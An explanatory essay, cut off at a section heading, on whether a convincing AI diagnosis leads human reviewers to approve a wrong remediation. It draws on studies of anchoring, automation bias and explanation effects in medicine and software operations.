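# Does a Convincing AI Diagnosis Make Humans Approve the Wrong Remediation?

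## Diagnosis and remediation as two separate judgments

Hospitals, power plants, airlines and software companies use automated systems that detect problems, work out a likely cause and propose a response. Often a person must approve the response before anything happens. That person sees both a diagnosis and a remediation. The diagnosis is a claim about what is causing the problem, such as a disease, an engine fault or a software bug. The remediation is the action proposed to fix it, which in medicine is the treatment. Psychologists, engineers and physicians have long studied how people handle advice from machines. A narrower question is whether a persuasive diagnosis leads people to approve a remediation they should reject.

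In a hypothetical case, a man is in a small hospital at two in the morning. He has had chest pain for ninety minutes, and the nearest hospital with a heart unit is three hours away by road. An AI system analyses his electrocardiogram and reports to the doctor on duty, with 96 percent confidence, that a clot is blocking an artery at the front of the heart. It identifies the parts of the tracing that fit this diagnosis and proposes tenecteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. Below the text is an "Approve" button.

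The doctor has one button but must decide both whether a clot is causing the pain and whether this man should get this drug. The electrocardiogram is good evidence about the clot but nearly useless for deciding on the drug, because that decision depends on facts it doesn't show, such as what happened to the man last month and how soon an ambulance could get him to the heart unit.

### Four combinations

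The diagnosis and the remediation can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible cases. The table shows each one for the small hospital and for a web service that keeps crashing.

| Diagnosis | Action | In the hospital | In the web service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A clot blocks the artery, nothing in the man's history speaks against the drug, and the heart unit is too far away. | The latest release leaks memory. Going back to the previous release stops the crashes. |
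| Right | Wrong | A clot blocks the artery, but the man recently had a bleed in the brain. | The latest release leaks memory, but it also converted the database to a format that the previous release cannot read. |
| Wrong | Right | The system reports a heart attack and proposes a transfer to the heart unit. The man has a tear in the aorta, and the surgeons he needs work there too. | The system blames a memory leak. The real cause is a bad setting that came with the same release, so going back cures it anyway. |
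| Wrong | Wrong | The system reports a heart attack and proposes the drug. The man has a tear in the aorta, and the drug makes the bleeding worse. | The system blames the latest release. The real cause is a full disk, and going back removes a security repair while the crashes go on. |

A right diagnosis paired with a wrong action deserves the most attention, because the usual advice to double-check the machine can fail in that case. The *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS*, the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association's guideline for heart attacks and related conditions, lists the clot-dissolving drug as a standard treatment for this kind of heart attack. It suits patients whose symptoms began less than 12 hours ago and who cannot get within 120 minutes to a catheter laboratory, where a cardiologist can open the artery from the inside. But any earlier bleed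 inside the skull or a suspected tear in the aorta is an absolute contraindication. For patients who cannot have the drug, the guideline recommends transfer to a hospital with a catheter laboratory.

Suppose the doctor carefully checks the diagnosis again. A second electrocardiogram and a blood test both fit a heart attack, and a cardiologist on the phone agrees. These findings are all correct and make the doctor surer, but none of them leads anyone to the line in the chart about the brain bleed.

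*Successful Percutaneous Balloon Angioplasty in a Patient Presenting With STEMI* describes a patient whose diagnosis was clear but whom the routine treatment could have killed. The 54-year-old woman came to hospital with a stroke, and doctors removed the clot from her brain. Soon afterwards, in intensive care, she complained of nausea and chest discomfort, and an electrocardiogram showed an acute heart attack. Doctors normally give anti-clotting drugs first, but she also had bleeding inside the skull, which ruled them out. Her doctors opened the artery with a balloon without starting the drugs.

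A wrong remediation is an action that a competent reviewer with the available facts would reject, whether or not the diagnosis is right. This definition excludes hindsight. If no record of the brain bleed existed and nobody could have learned of it, the doctor who approved the drug approved a reasonable action that turned out badly. Reviewers can also accept a wrong diagnosis without approving a wrong remediation. The software team that goes back a release for the wrong reason, for example, still takes an acceptable action. Counting every wrong diagnosis that a reviewer accepts would therefore overstate the damage.

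### Anchoring, automation bias, commission errors and overreliance

Four terms from psychology and human factors recur in this subject, and writers sometimes use them as if they were interchangeable.

Anchoring happens when a person's final judgment stays too close to whatever they saw first, even if it was irrelevant. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 percent in groups that got a 10 and 45 percent in groups that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

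Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report lists anchoring on the first suggestion separately, as a mental shortcut that designers might try to counteract. Anchoring depends on the order in which information arrives, but a person can show automation bias even when the machine's answer comes last.

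A person makes a commission error by carrying out or approving a wrong action because a machine recommended it, and an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka measured both in a simulated flight task, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Students in one group had an automated aid that gave instructions, and they knew that the aid could be wrong while their gauges and map were always right. On six occasions, the aid's instruction conflicted with the gauges or map. The students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, and only one student never did. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were.

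Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, pair it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, and list automation bias among the mechanisms researchers propose to explain it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which counts a case only if the person first decided correctly, then saw wrong advice, then switched. This isolates the AI's influence but leaves out everyone whose first decision already matched the advice.

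If the doctor approves the clot-dissolving drug for the man with the brain bleed, that is both a commission error and an instance of overreliance. The doctor may have fixed on the heart attack because the message came before the chart (anchoring), or may have relied on the message instead of looking at the chart (automation bias). The right fix depends on the explanation. Hiding the message until the doctor has written down a first opinion should help against anchoring, but may do little for someone who defers to the machine whenever its answer appears. Overreliance can also occur without a commission error, as when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis but refuses the drug for some other reason.

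Experience probably doesn't protect people much from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found it in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

### A benchmark for sound approval

Judging an approval wrong requires a standard for a right one. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed such a standard for treatment under an uncertain diagnosis. Eeckhoudt (2002), in *The Case of Diagnostic Risks in a Single Risk Environment*, traces the idea of a treatment threshold to their 1975 paper, and they extended the idea in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

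The derivation is short, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treating a patient who has it brings a net benefit B compared with leaving that patient untreated. Treating a patient who does not have it does a net harm H. On average, treatment is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

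p > H/(B+H)

Here the treatment's effectiveness is hidden inside B. For an approval request it helps to bring it into the open, since it is exactly what the second judgment is about. Let e be the probability that the action works if the diagnosis is right, B the benefit of success, and H the harm of failure. If the action can work only when the diagnosis is right, the chance of success is p × e. The same steps then give a rule for approval:

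p × e > H/(B+H)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of success above which an action is worth its risk. With B = 3 and H = 2, it is 2/5, or 0.4.

| p (diagnosis is right) | e (action works if it is) | p × e | Decision at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Reject |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | Approve |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.21 | Reject |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Reject |

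With an effective action (e = 0.9), a reviewer whose belief in the diagnosis rises from 0.4 to 0.6 should switch from rejecting to approving, whether or not the rise is warranted. The approval is sound if the explanation contained real evidence. If the explanation was merely fluent, the reviewer's mistake was becoming more confident in the diagnosis, and the decision to approve still followed correctly from that belief.

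When the action is poor (e = 0.35), no amount of belief in the diagnosis is enough to justify approval, because the chance of success is only 0.35 even if the reviewer is certain of the diagnosis. A reviewer who becomes more likely to approve this action as they grow surer of the diagnosis is making a different mistake, called carry-over. Carry-over means that approval rises with belief in the diagnosis by more than the diagnosis justifies, and in this case it justifies no rise.

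Giving the drug to the man with the brain bleed is a poor action, even though it may dissolve his clot as well as anyone's. An open artery with a new bleed in the brain is not a success, so his e is low. His H is also far above 2, which raises the threshold.

The rule's simplifications can change the answer. Some actions work even when the diagnosis is wrong, as rolling back a release often does. If the action has a chance q of working when the diagnosis is wrong, the overall chance of success becomes p × e + (1 − p) × q. With p at 0.4, e at 0.9 and q at 0.5, the chance is 0.66, well over the threshold, so the reviewer can approve the action without much confidence in the diagnosis.

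Harm may also fall on everyone who gets the treatment, including those it helps. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a version of the threshold for that case, which in the notation used here requires p × e to exceed H/B. With the same numbers, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.67, so the one approval in the table becomes a rejection. They also let patients weigh harms and benefits differently. A patient for whom the harm counts double (H = 4) has a threshold of 0.57 under the original rule, and should refuse a treatment that another patient with the same chances would accept. Two careful reviewers can therefore agree on the diagnosis and the odds but disagree about the action. In all these variations, a reviewer has to know something about the action that the diagnosis does not supply.

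A reviewer facing an AI system can also send a request back with a question instead of approving or rejecting it. This is like the zone between the two thresholds in Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 model, where the doctor should order a test before deciding. The most useful question may well be about the action rather than the diagnosis. For example, if a patient should not have a drug in any case, a further test for a heart attack cannot change the decision about giving it.

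### The claim as four premises

The worry that a convincing diagnosis gets wrong remediations approved can now be broken into four parts:

1. A good explanation raises belief in a wrong diagnosis.
2. Seeing the diagnosis first weakens the reviewer's independent judgment.
3. Belief in the diagnosis carries over to the action.
4. Reviewers do not check the action separately.

Each premise is plausible but could be false. The premise about explanations rests on the idea that generative AI gives reasons along with its answers, and people may mistake coherence for quality. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* argues that a fluent explanation may increase credibility even when its reasoning is weak.

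The concern with seeing the diagnosis first is broader than anchoring on a number. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, starts from the premise that early advice can shape how people understand the problem by steering them toward some cues and away from others. For example, a doctor who has just read "heart attack" may look for heart disease in the chart and skim past neurology.

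Research on how people judge chains of events gives carry-over some indirect support. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, a probability of 0.50, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, a probability of 0.48. Most chose the seven draws. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the probability of a single step and adjusting too little for the others. An approval similarly depends on a chain of events, because the diagnosis must be right and the action must work. If a reviewer sees "96 percent confidence" beside the diagnosis, and the action has a 40 percent chance of working when the diagnosis is right, the chance of both is about 38 percent. A reviewer who starts at 96 and adjusts too little will end up well above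 that. However, the participants were betting on marbles, not making medical decisions, and they had no chart to consult.

*How do physicians decide to treat* also provides evidence that people can judge an action on its own merits. In the study, 41 physicians decided whether to treat a patient with a suspected clot in the lung. In the basic version of the case, 98 percent chose treatment, but only 39 percent did in a version with a higher treatment threshold. For a case of leukaemia, the share fell from 66 to 20 percent. These physicians plainly did not treat a probable diagnosis as sufficient reason to treat. But the vignettes included the relevant risk, so the results don't show whether a reviewer would look for a risk that the approval request leaves out, or give it enough weight after finding it. Skitka drew the same distinction for commission errors, which could come from never consulting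 the other instruments or from consulting them and discounting what they show.

The argument does not always need all four premises. If the diagnosis is wrong and the action fails for that reason, a persuasive explanation can cause the wrong approval by itself, because it inflates p and even a reviewer who follows the benchmark perfectly then approves. Clinicians do choose worse treatments when wrong advice comes with an explanation, but inflated p could produce that result without any carry-over. If the diagnosis is right and the action is wrong, believing the diagnosis is harmless in itself, and something else has to go wrong for the reviewer to approve the action.

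Reviewers who approve every remediation without checking it will approve plenty of wrong ones, but they would do the same with a one-line diagnosis. So neither a failure to check nor a count of wrong approvals is enough to show that a convincing diagnosis makes a difference.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The cleanest test keeps the diagnosis true throughout and varies how convincing it is and whether the proposed action is right. In the heart attack example, the plain version of the message names the disease, and the convincing version adds the electrocardiogram findings, a line of reasoning and a confident tone. Both propose the same drug in the same words. For half of the reviewers, the patient's chart contains nothing against the drug, and for the other half it records an earlier brain bleed. The researchers randomly assign each reviewer to one of the four resulting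 groups, let everyone open the chart, and count approvals.

The key comparison is between the two groups whose patient had the bleed. The drug would be wrong for him even if the heart attack were certain, so any extra approvals under the convincing message are carry-over, and the researchers do not need to know how strongly each reviewer believed the diagnosis. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 in 100 reviewers approve after the plain message and 35 in 100 after the convincing one. The explanation then accounts for 15 wrong approvals per 100 reviewers. If 60 in 100 approve in both groups, the hospital has a serious problem with checking that the explanation did not cause.

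The study includes groups whose patient can safely take the drug because a reviewer could avoid every wrong approval by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the general point that a test must measure both whether reviewers catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone. It would not be a concern if reviewers approved the right drug more often after the convincing message, since the message gives a reviewer who was unsure of the diagnosis reasons to believe it.

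The convincing message must not contain anything that bears on the drug's safety, or it will change e as well as p. It should not take much longer to read, or tired reviewers may skip the chart just because the message is long. The researchers should ask about belief in the diagnosis and about the drug's chances only after the decision, because asking earlier would prompt people to judge the two separately.

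Trust questionnaires don't reliably show how often people approve wrong recommendations, so approvals need to be counted too. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, people reported lower trust in the wrong recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. Reviewers' expertise also matters. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. A novice may approve the drug simply because they don't know that a brain bleed rules it out.

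This design tests carry-over but not the premises about explanations and order. To test those, researchers would make the diagnosis false in half of the cases and have half of the reviewers commit to their own judgment before the message appears. False diagnoses also require a different action, one that can be right even when the diagnosis is wrong, so rolling back a software release would work better than giving a clot-dissolving drug. With both additions, the design would have sixteen groups, preferably made up of people who do this work professionally.

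## Whether a good explanation makes a wrong diagnosis more believable

The first premise is that a good explanation raises people's belief in a wrong diagnosis. Psychologists studied this long before AI systems gave reasons for their answers, first by asking people to explain things to themselves and later by rearranging the evidence that mock jurors heard. Recent experiments are more like an approval request, because they show people an AI system's diagnosis and vary the reasons given for that diagnosis.

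### Explaining a claim and believing it

In 1977 the psychologists Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz gave people case histories of psychiatric patients. Each person then explained in writing why a patient might later do something such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, call this the first demonstration of the effect and cite later ones involving elections, sporting events and people's own anagram scores. In one study of invented social theories, the extra confidence was still there a week later.

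Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed that people explain how something could be true by temporarily assuming it is true and then looking at how well it accounts for the evidence. That assumption changes how they frame the problem, weigh the evidence and search for more, which raises their confidence in the hypothesis at the expense of the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it, even if they never meant to endorse it.

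A doctor has to imagine a blocked artery to follow an explanation of why an electrocardiogram fits one. If Koehler is right, the doctor will then be more inclined to see an ambiguous wave in the tracing as a sign of a blockage, and will less easily think of another cause, such as a tear in the aorta.

Hirt and Markman tried to correct the bias by having people explain a second outcome as well. In their experiments this worked even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, as long as people found it plausible. The results suggested that people who had explained one alternative went on to consider others that nobody had mentioned.

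These people all wrote their own explanations, whereas someone reviewing an AI system's message reads one. The effect seems to extend to readers. Tešić and Hahn call it a consistent finding that providing an explanation for an event increases confidence in it. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* also showed that people without clear information about probabilities rely on simplicity instead. Those who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation then overestimated how common its cause was. People could set aside their preference for simplicity when the probabilities plainly favoured a more complex explanation. A reviewer who doesn't know how often each problem occurs is therefore more likely to believe a message that attributes every crash to one bad release than one that attributes them to a full disk and a bad setting together.

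### Evidence arranged as a story

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, varied how easily people could form an explanation while keeping the evidence the same. They had 130 college students act as jurors, listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, and choose between guilty of murder and not guilty. Fifty sentences favoured the prosecution and fifty the defence. They arranged each side's sentences either in the order the events happened (story order) or in the order witnesses had described them at the trial (witness order). The table gives the share of students who chose guilty.

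| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Rearranging the sentences of evidence raised the share of guilty verdicts from 31 to 78 percent. When both sides' evidence was arranged as a story, or neither side's was, the rate stayed near 60 percent. A story therefore helped most when the other side didn't have one. An AI diagnosis often has that advantage, because it gives a cause and its effects in order, while the facts against it are scattered through a chart or log in the order they were recorded.

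The experiment has no right answer to compare the verdicts with, so it shows that the arrangement of evidence affects judgments, but not that it makes them less accurate. The students also heard the evidence only once, on tape, whereas a doctor can reread the chart.

Pennington and Hastie developed a more general theory from this work, that people facing a lot of evidence build a causal account of it, then choose the action that best matches the account without returning to the evidence. If that holds for approvals, it would help explain carry-over. Murder verdicts are a poor test of the theory, though, because a verdict depends mostly on what happened, while the right treatment depends on much besides the disease.

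A rival explanation does not always help either. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) reports an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. The weak alternative apparently made the prosecution's account seem stronger.

### Written reasons and untrained readers

Early experiments with medical AI often used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the system's answer. In a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians judged why patients had acute respiratory failure. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heat maps, the loss was 9.1 points, but that difference could be due to chance. The heat maps did not clearly help the clinicians or make the wrong predictions more believable.

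Written explanations looked worse in a 2024 study by Kayser and colleagues, in which 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI help. The text led to considerable overreliance on the AI, and adding heat maps reduced it. After that study, the useful question was how the risk of being misled depends on the type of explanation and the reader.

The largest study of that question is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in its final form in August 2026. The figures here are from the 2025 preprint, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the journal version. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Each person judged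 every photograph once with the AI's answer and once without it. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

Participants were randomly assigned to groups. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people working without the AI.

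| Added to the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. In this experiment, each addition made people more likely to go along with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation that helped people check the answer would have increased the gains and reduced the losses.

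Because there were only two possible answers, a loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong means that people moved to its wrong answer. The prediction alone accounted for most of this loss, lowering accuracy by 14.6 points. Adding a written explanation lowered it by another 6.5 points, or 4.8 after adjustment for differences between participants (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). This is the most direct support for the premise. The effect is real but fairly small, and the estimate is very imprecise.

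The written explanation also gave the highest average accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58 percent of the time (6.5/(4.8 + 6.5)), and here the AI was right 83 percent of the time. A company that chose a format by average accuracy would pick the one that makes the AI's errors most believable. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much harm the errors do, and a missed melanoma does far more harm than a needless visit to a doctor.

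Untrained readers seem to find explanations more convincing when they are vague or generic, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study. The statistics in the preprint support a narrower claim. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with written explanations did 11.7 points better than those with heat maps and 9.2 points better than those with similar images. This comparison covers only correct diagnoses, so it does not prove that vagueness makes a wrong diagnosis more believable.

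The examples from the AI's mistakes still make it plausible that a good explanation makes a wrong diagnosis more believable. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the explanations but many references to ambiguous criteria that the photograph only partly met. In one case, the AI labelled a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma and noted that its two halves did not match. Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so an untrained person who looks for a mismatch will probably find one. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the link between how sure people were and how often they were right. Tone may account for some of this, because the researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

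People reviewing an AI's advice sometimes know something the system does not, as the doctor would after opening the chart and finding the brain bleed. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how showing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge. Their 752 participants decided whether to hire job candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation, and earned money for correct decisions. In the first 20 rounds, they saw each candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

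Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking, and others saw a short or a long version of its reasoning. In the later rounds, participants agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time without the reasoning, 81.3 percent with the short version and 81.7 percent with the long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Anchoring on the AI's answer cannot easily explain the difference, because everyone had already committed to a decision.

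"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for a loss of two or three points. Part of the loss may also have occurred because the reasoning had modestly raised accuracy in the earlier rounds, which left less to gain. Hiring decisions based on three ratings are also very different from diagnosis. Still, the result counts against expecting a reviewer's private knowledge to protect against a persuasive message. Participants had a fact in front of them that they knew the AI lacked, and they still gave it somewhat less weight after reading the AI's reasoning.

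### Doctors and radiologists

The best evidence against the idea that a good explanation makes a wrong diagnosis more believable comes from people who know the subject. Xu and colleagues ran a harder version of their experiment with 153 primary care doctors, who looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right about 79 percent of the time. The doctors benefited when it was right, but their accuracy barely changed when it was wrong, whatever explanation came with the answer.

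The written explanations also seem to have made these doctors better at judging their own accuracy. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With the written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit held up when the AI was wrong. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains the contrast with lay people by noting that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

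The doctors' steady accuracy is only limited reassurance, because on their own they put the right diagnosis first in just 11.5 percent of cases, which left little room for a drop. A doctor who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but the switch doesn't change their accuracy. A better measure would count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

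Xu and colleagues have a fairer comparison, because they gave the same task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the doctors to be "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But this measure has a similar weakness. Someone with an 11.5 percent chance of getting a case right without any AI would miss two cases in a row about 78 percent of the time, and would look deferential if the AI happened to be wrong on those two. The difference between students and doctors is still some evidence that students defer more, although it was small. Among doctors, the share who were deferential also rose by 19 points when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own first judgment, more than with any other format.

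According to MIT's account, the clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for the written explanation. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample like this one.

Radiologists provide a better test, since they did well enough without AI that wrong advice could make them less accurate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. A control group worked without AI. The others had help from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

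| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Where the table shows a range, the figure depends on whether the explanation was also wrong. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. For these experts, three times as much text did not make a wrong diagnosis more believable, which contradicts the premise that a more convincing explanation would.

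Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but radiologists rejected errors just as often when they saw the near-bare diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the near-bare diagnosis may instead have arisen because the AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and because radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept a correct diagnosis that came with a flawed explanation.

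The researchers accounted for the AI's uneven accuracy in two ways, with different results. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this check excludes many of the informative cases, so it is inconclusive. The AI's reasoning also led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, which is very little evidence about how experts handle errors.

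Explanations also helped dermatologists on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists used an AI that gave reasons in the terms they use themselves. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and clearing harmless moles, rose from 79.9 percent with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7 percent with the reasons, though only 34 improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, such explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. Higher trust is good when the system is right, but it would also be the first sign that a good explanation makes a wrong diagnosis more believable.

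An explanation that people ignore or cannot interpret will neither mislead nor help them, so results that show no effect need careful interpretation. This may be why clinicians in the 2023 JAMA experiment got little from the heat maps, and their result does not show that explanations are harmless when people do read them.

This evidence suggests that a good explanation makes a wrong diagnosis somewhat more believable to untrained people, but not generally to experts working in their own field. Many of the people who approve an AI's proposals fall between these groups. The doctor on duty in the small hospital can read an electrocardiogram but is not a cardiologist, and an engineer on call at night may know software well but not the failing service. Such people probably respond more like the medical students than like the radiologists. GPT-4 and GPT-4V are also old models. Newer ones make fewer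 mistakes, but their explanations for the remaining mistakes may well be harder to fault.

### Explanations that help a reviewer check

An explanation is evidence for a diagnosis only if it would probably have looked worse had the diagnosis been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose a reviewer compares the explanation with the case and finds no fault in it. Then:

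new odds = old odds × P(no fault found, if the diagnosis is right) / P(no fault found, if the diagnosis is wrong)

In this invented example, an untrained reviewer and a specialist are each 60 percent sure of a diagnosis, which is odds of 1.5. The untrained reviewer finds no fault in 95 percent of explanations, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The odds are therefore multiplied by 95/95, or 1, and this reviewer should be exactly as sure after reading the explanation as before. The specialist also finds no fault in 95 percent of explanations for right diagnoses, but in only 50 percent of those for wrong ones. Finding no fault therefore multiplies the specialist's odds by 95/50, raising them to 2.85, or 74 percent, while finding one multiplies them by 5/50, lowering them to 0.15, or 13 percent.

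If the action works 90 percent of the time when the diagnosis is right, and the action threshold is 0.4, the specialist should approve it in the first case and reject it in the second. The untrained reader has no grounds for becoming more confident, even if the text reads well enough to move them to 74 percent.

So the same explanation can help one person check a diagnosis but merely persuade another. The system's behaviour matters too. If a model's reasons look equally sound whether its answer is right or wrong, even a specialist can't use them to spot the errors. Kayser and colleagues found something similar among the doctors and students they studied. An explanation's usefulness depended on how much correct information it contained and on whether explanations contained more of it when the AI's answer was right.

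Errors are easier to find in specific statements than in general ones. A doctor told that "the pattern is typical of a blocked artery" has no particular detail to check. If the message names the leads in which the tracing rises and by how much, the doctor can check those leads and may find that the rise is absent, or that it appears in every lead, which would suggest a different disease.

It also helps if the explanation includes evidence that could count against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar images instead of persuasive text, because comparing pictures takes active effort. Their results give this little support, since people who saw similar images lost 17.0 points when the AI was wrong and people who saw only the prediction lost 14.6. All the similar images had the same label as the prediction. Someone who sees a mole that the AI has wrongly called melanoma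 next to several real melanomas will notice the resemblance. If the images also included the harmless moles that most resemble it, they would have a way to notice the error.

The radiologists who saw a list of alternatives followed the AI's wrong first choice far more often than the others did, although the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those seven cases. This is surprising because doctors learn to make such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. The juror research offers another possible explanation. The AI's list explained why each lower option was less likely, so the radiologists, like jurors who hear a weak defence, saw only weak alternatives to the first choice. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, by contrast, people had to build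 the case for the alternative themselves. The cases that the AI got wrong also differed between formats, so harder cases may account for some of the list's bad result.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, object to displayed reasoning on other grounds. They argue that the steps a model writes out may not be the process that produced its answer, and that people still take them as a sign of understanding and defer to them. They would actively discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. That goes too far if the reasons include statements about the patient that a doctor can verify. A doctor can check the tracing for a rise in a particular lead, however the model reached its answer. Their objection still applies to the model's actual reason for its diagnosis, which this check can't reveal. If a model chose its diagnosis because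 of the patient's age and then wrote a paragraph about the tracing, every statement in the paragraph could be true and the doctor still wouldn't know the real reason.

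## Whether it matters that the AI's diagnosis is seen first

The second premise is that seeing the diagnosis first weakens a reviewer's independent judgment. "First" can mean that the reviewer reads the AI's message before forming a view of the case, or that the message gives the diagnosis before the action. Both are true in the small hospital, where the doctor reads the message before studying the tracing or the chart, and the clot comes before the drug in the message.

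A hospital could independently change when the doctor sees the AI's message and what the message lists first. It could hide the message until the doctor has recorded an opinion, or leave the timing alone and move the drug to the top. Nearly all experiments vary only when the AI's answer appears. They are useful evidence on whether a doctor will wrongly accept a diagnosis of heart attack, but much weaker evidence on whether a doctor who is right about the diagnosis will approve a drug that the patient should not have.

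### Judging before or after the AI

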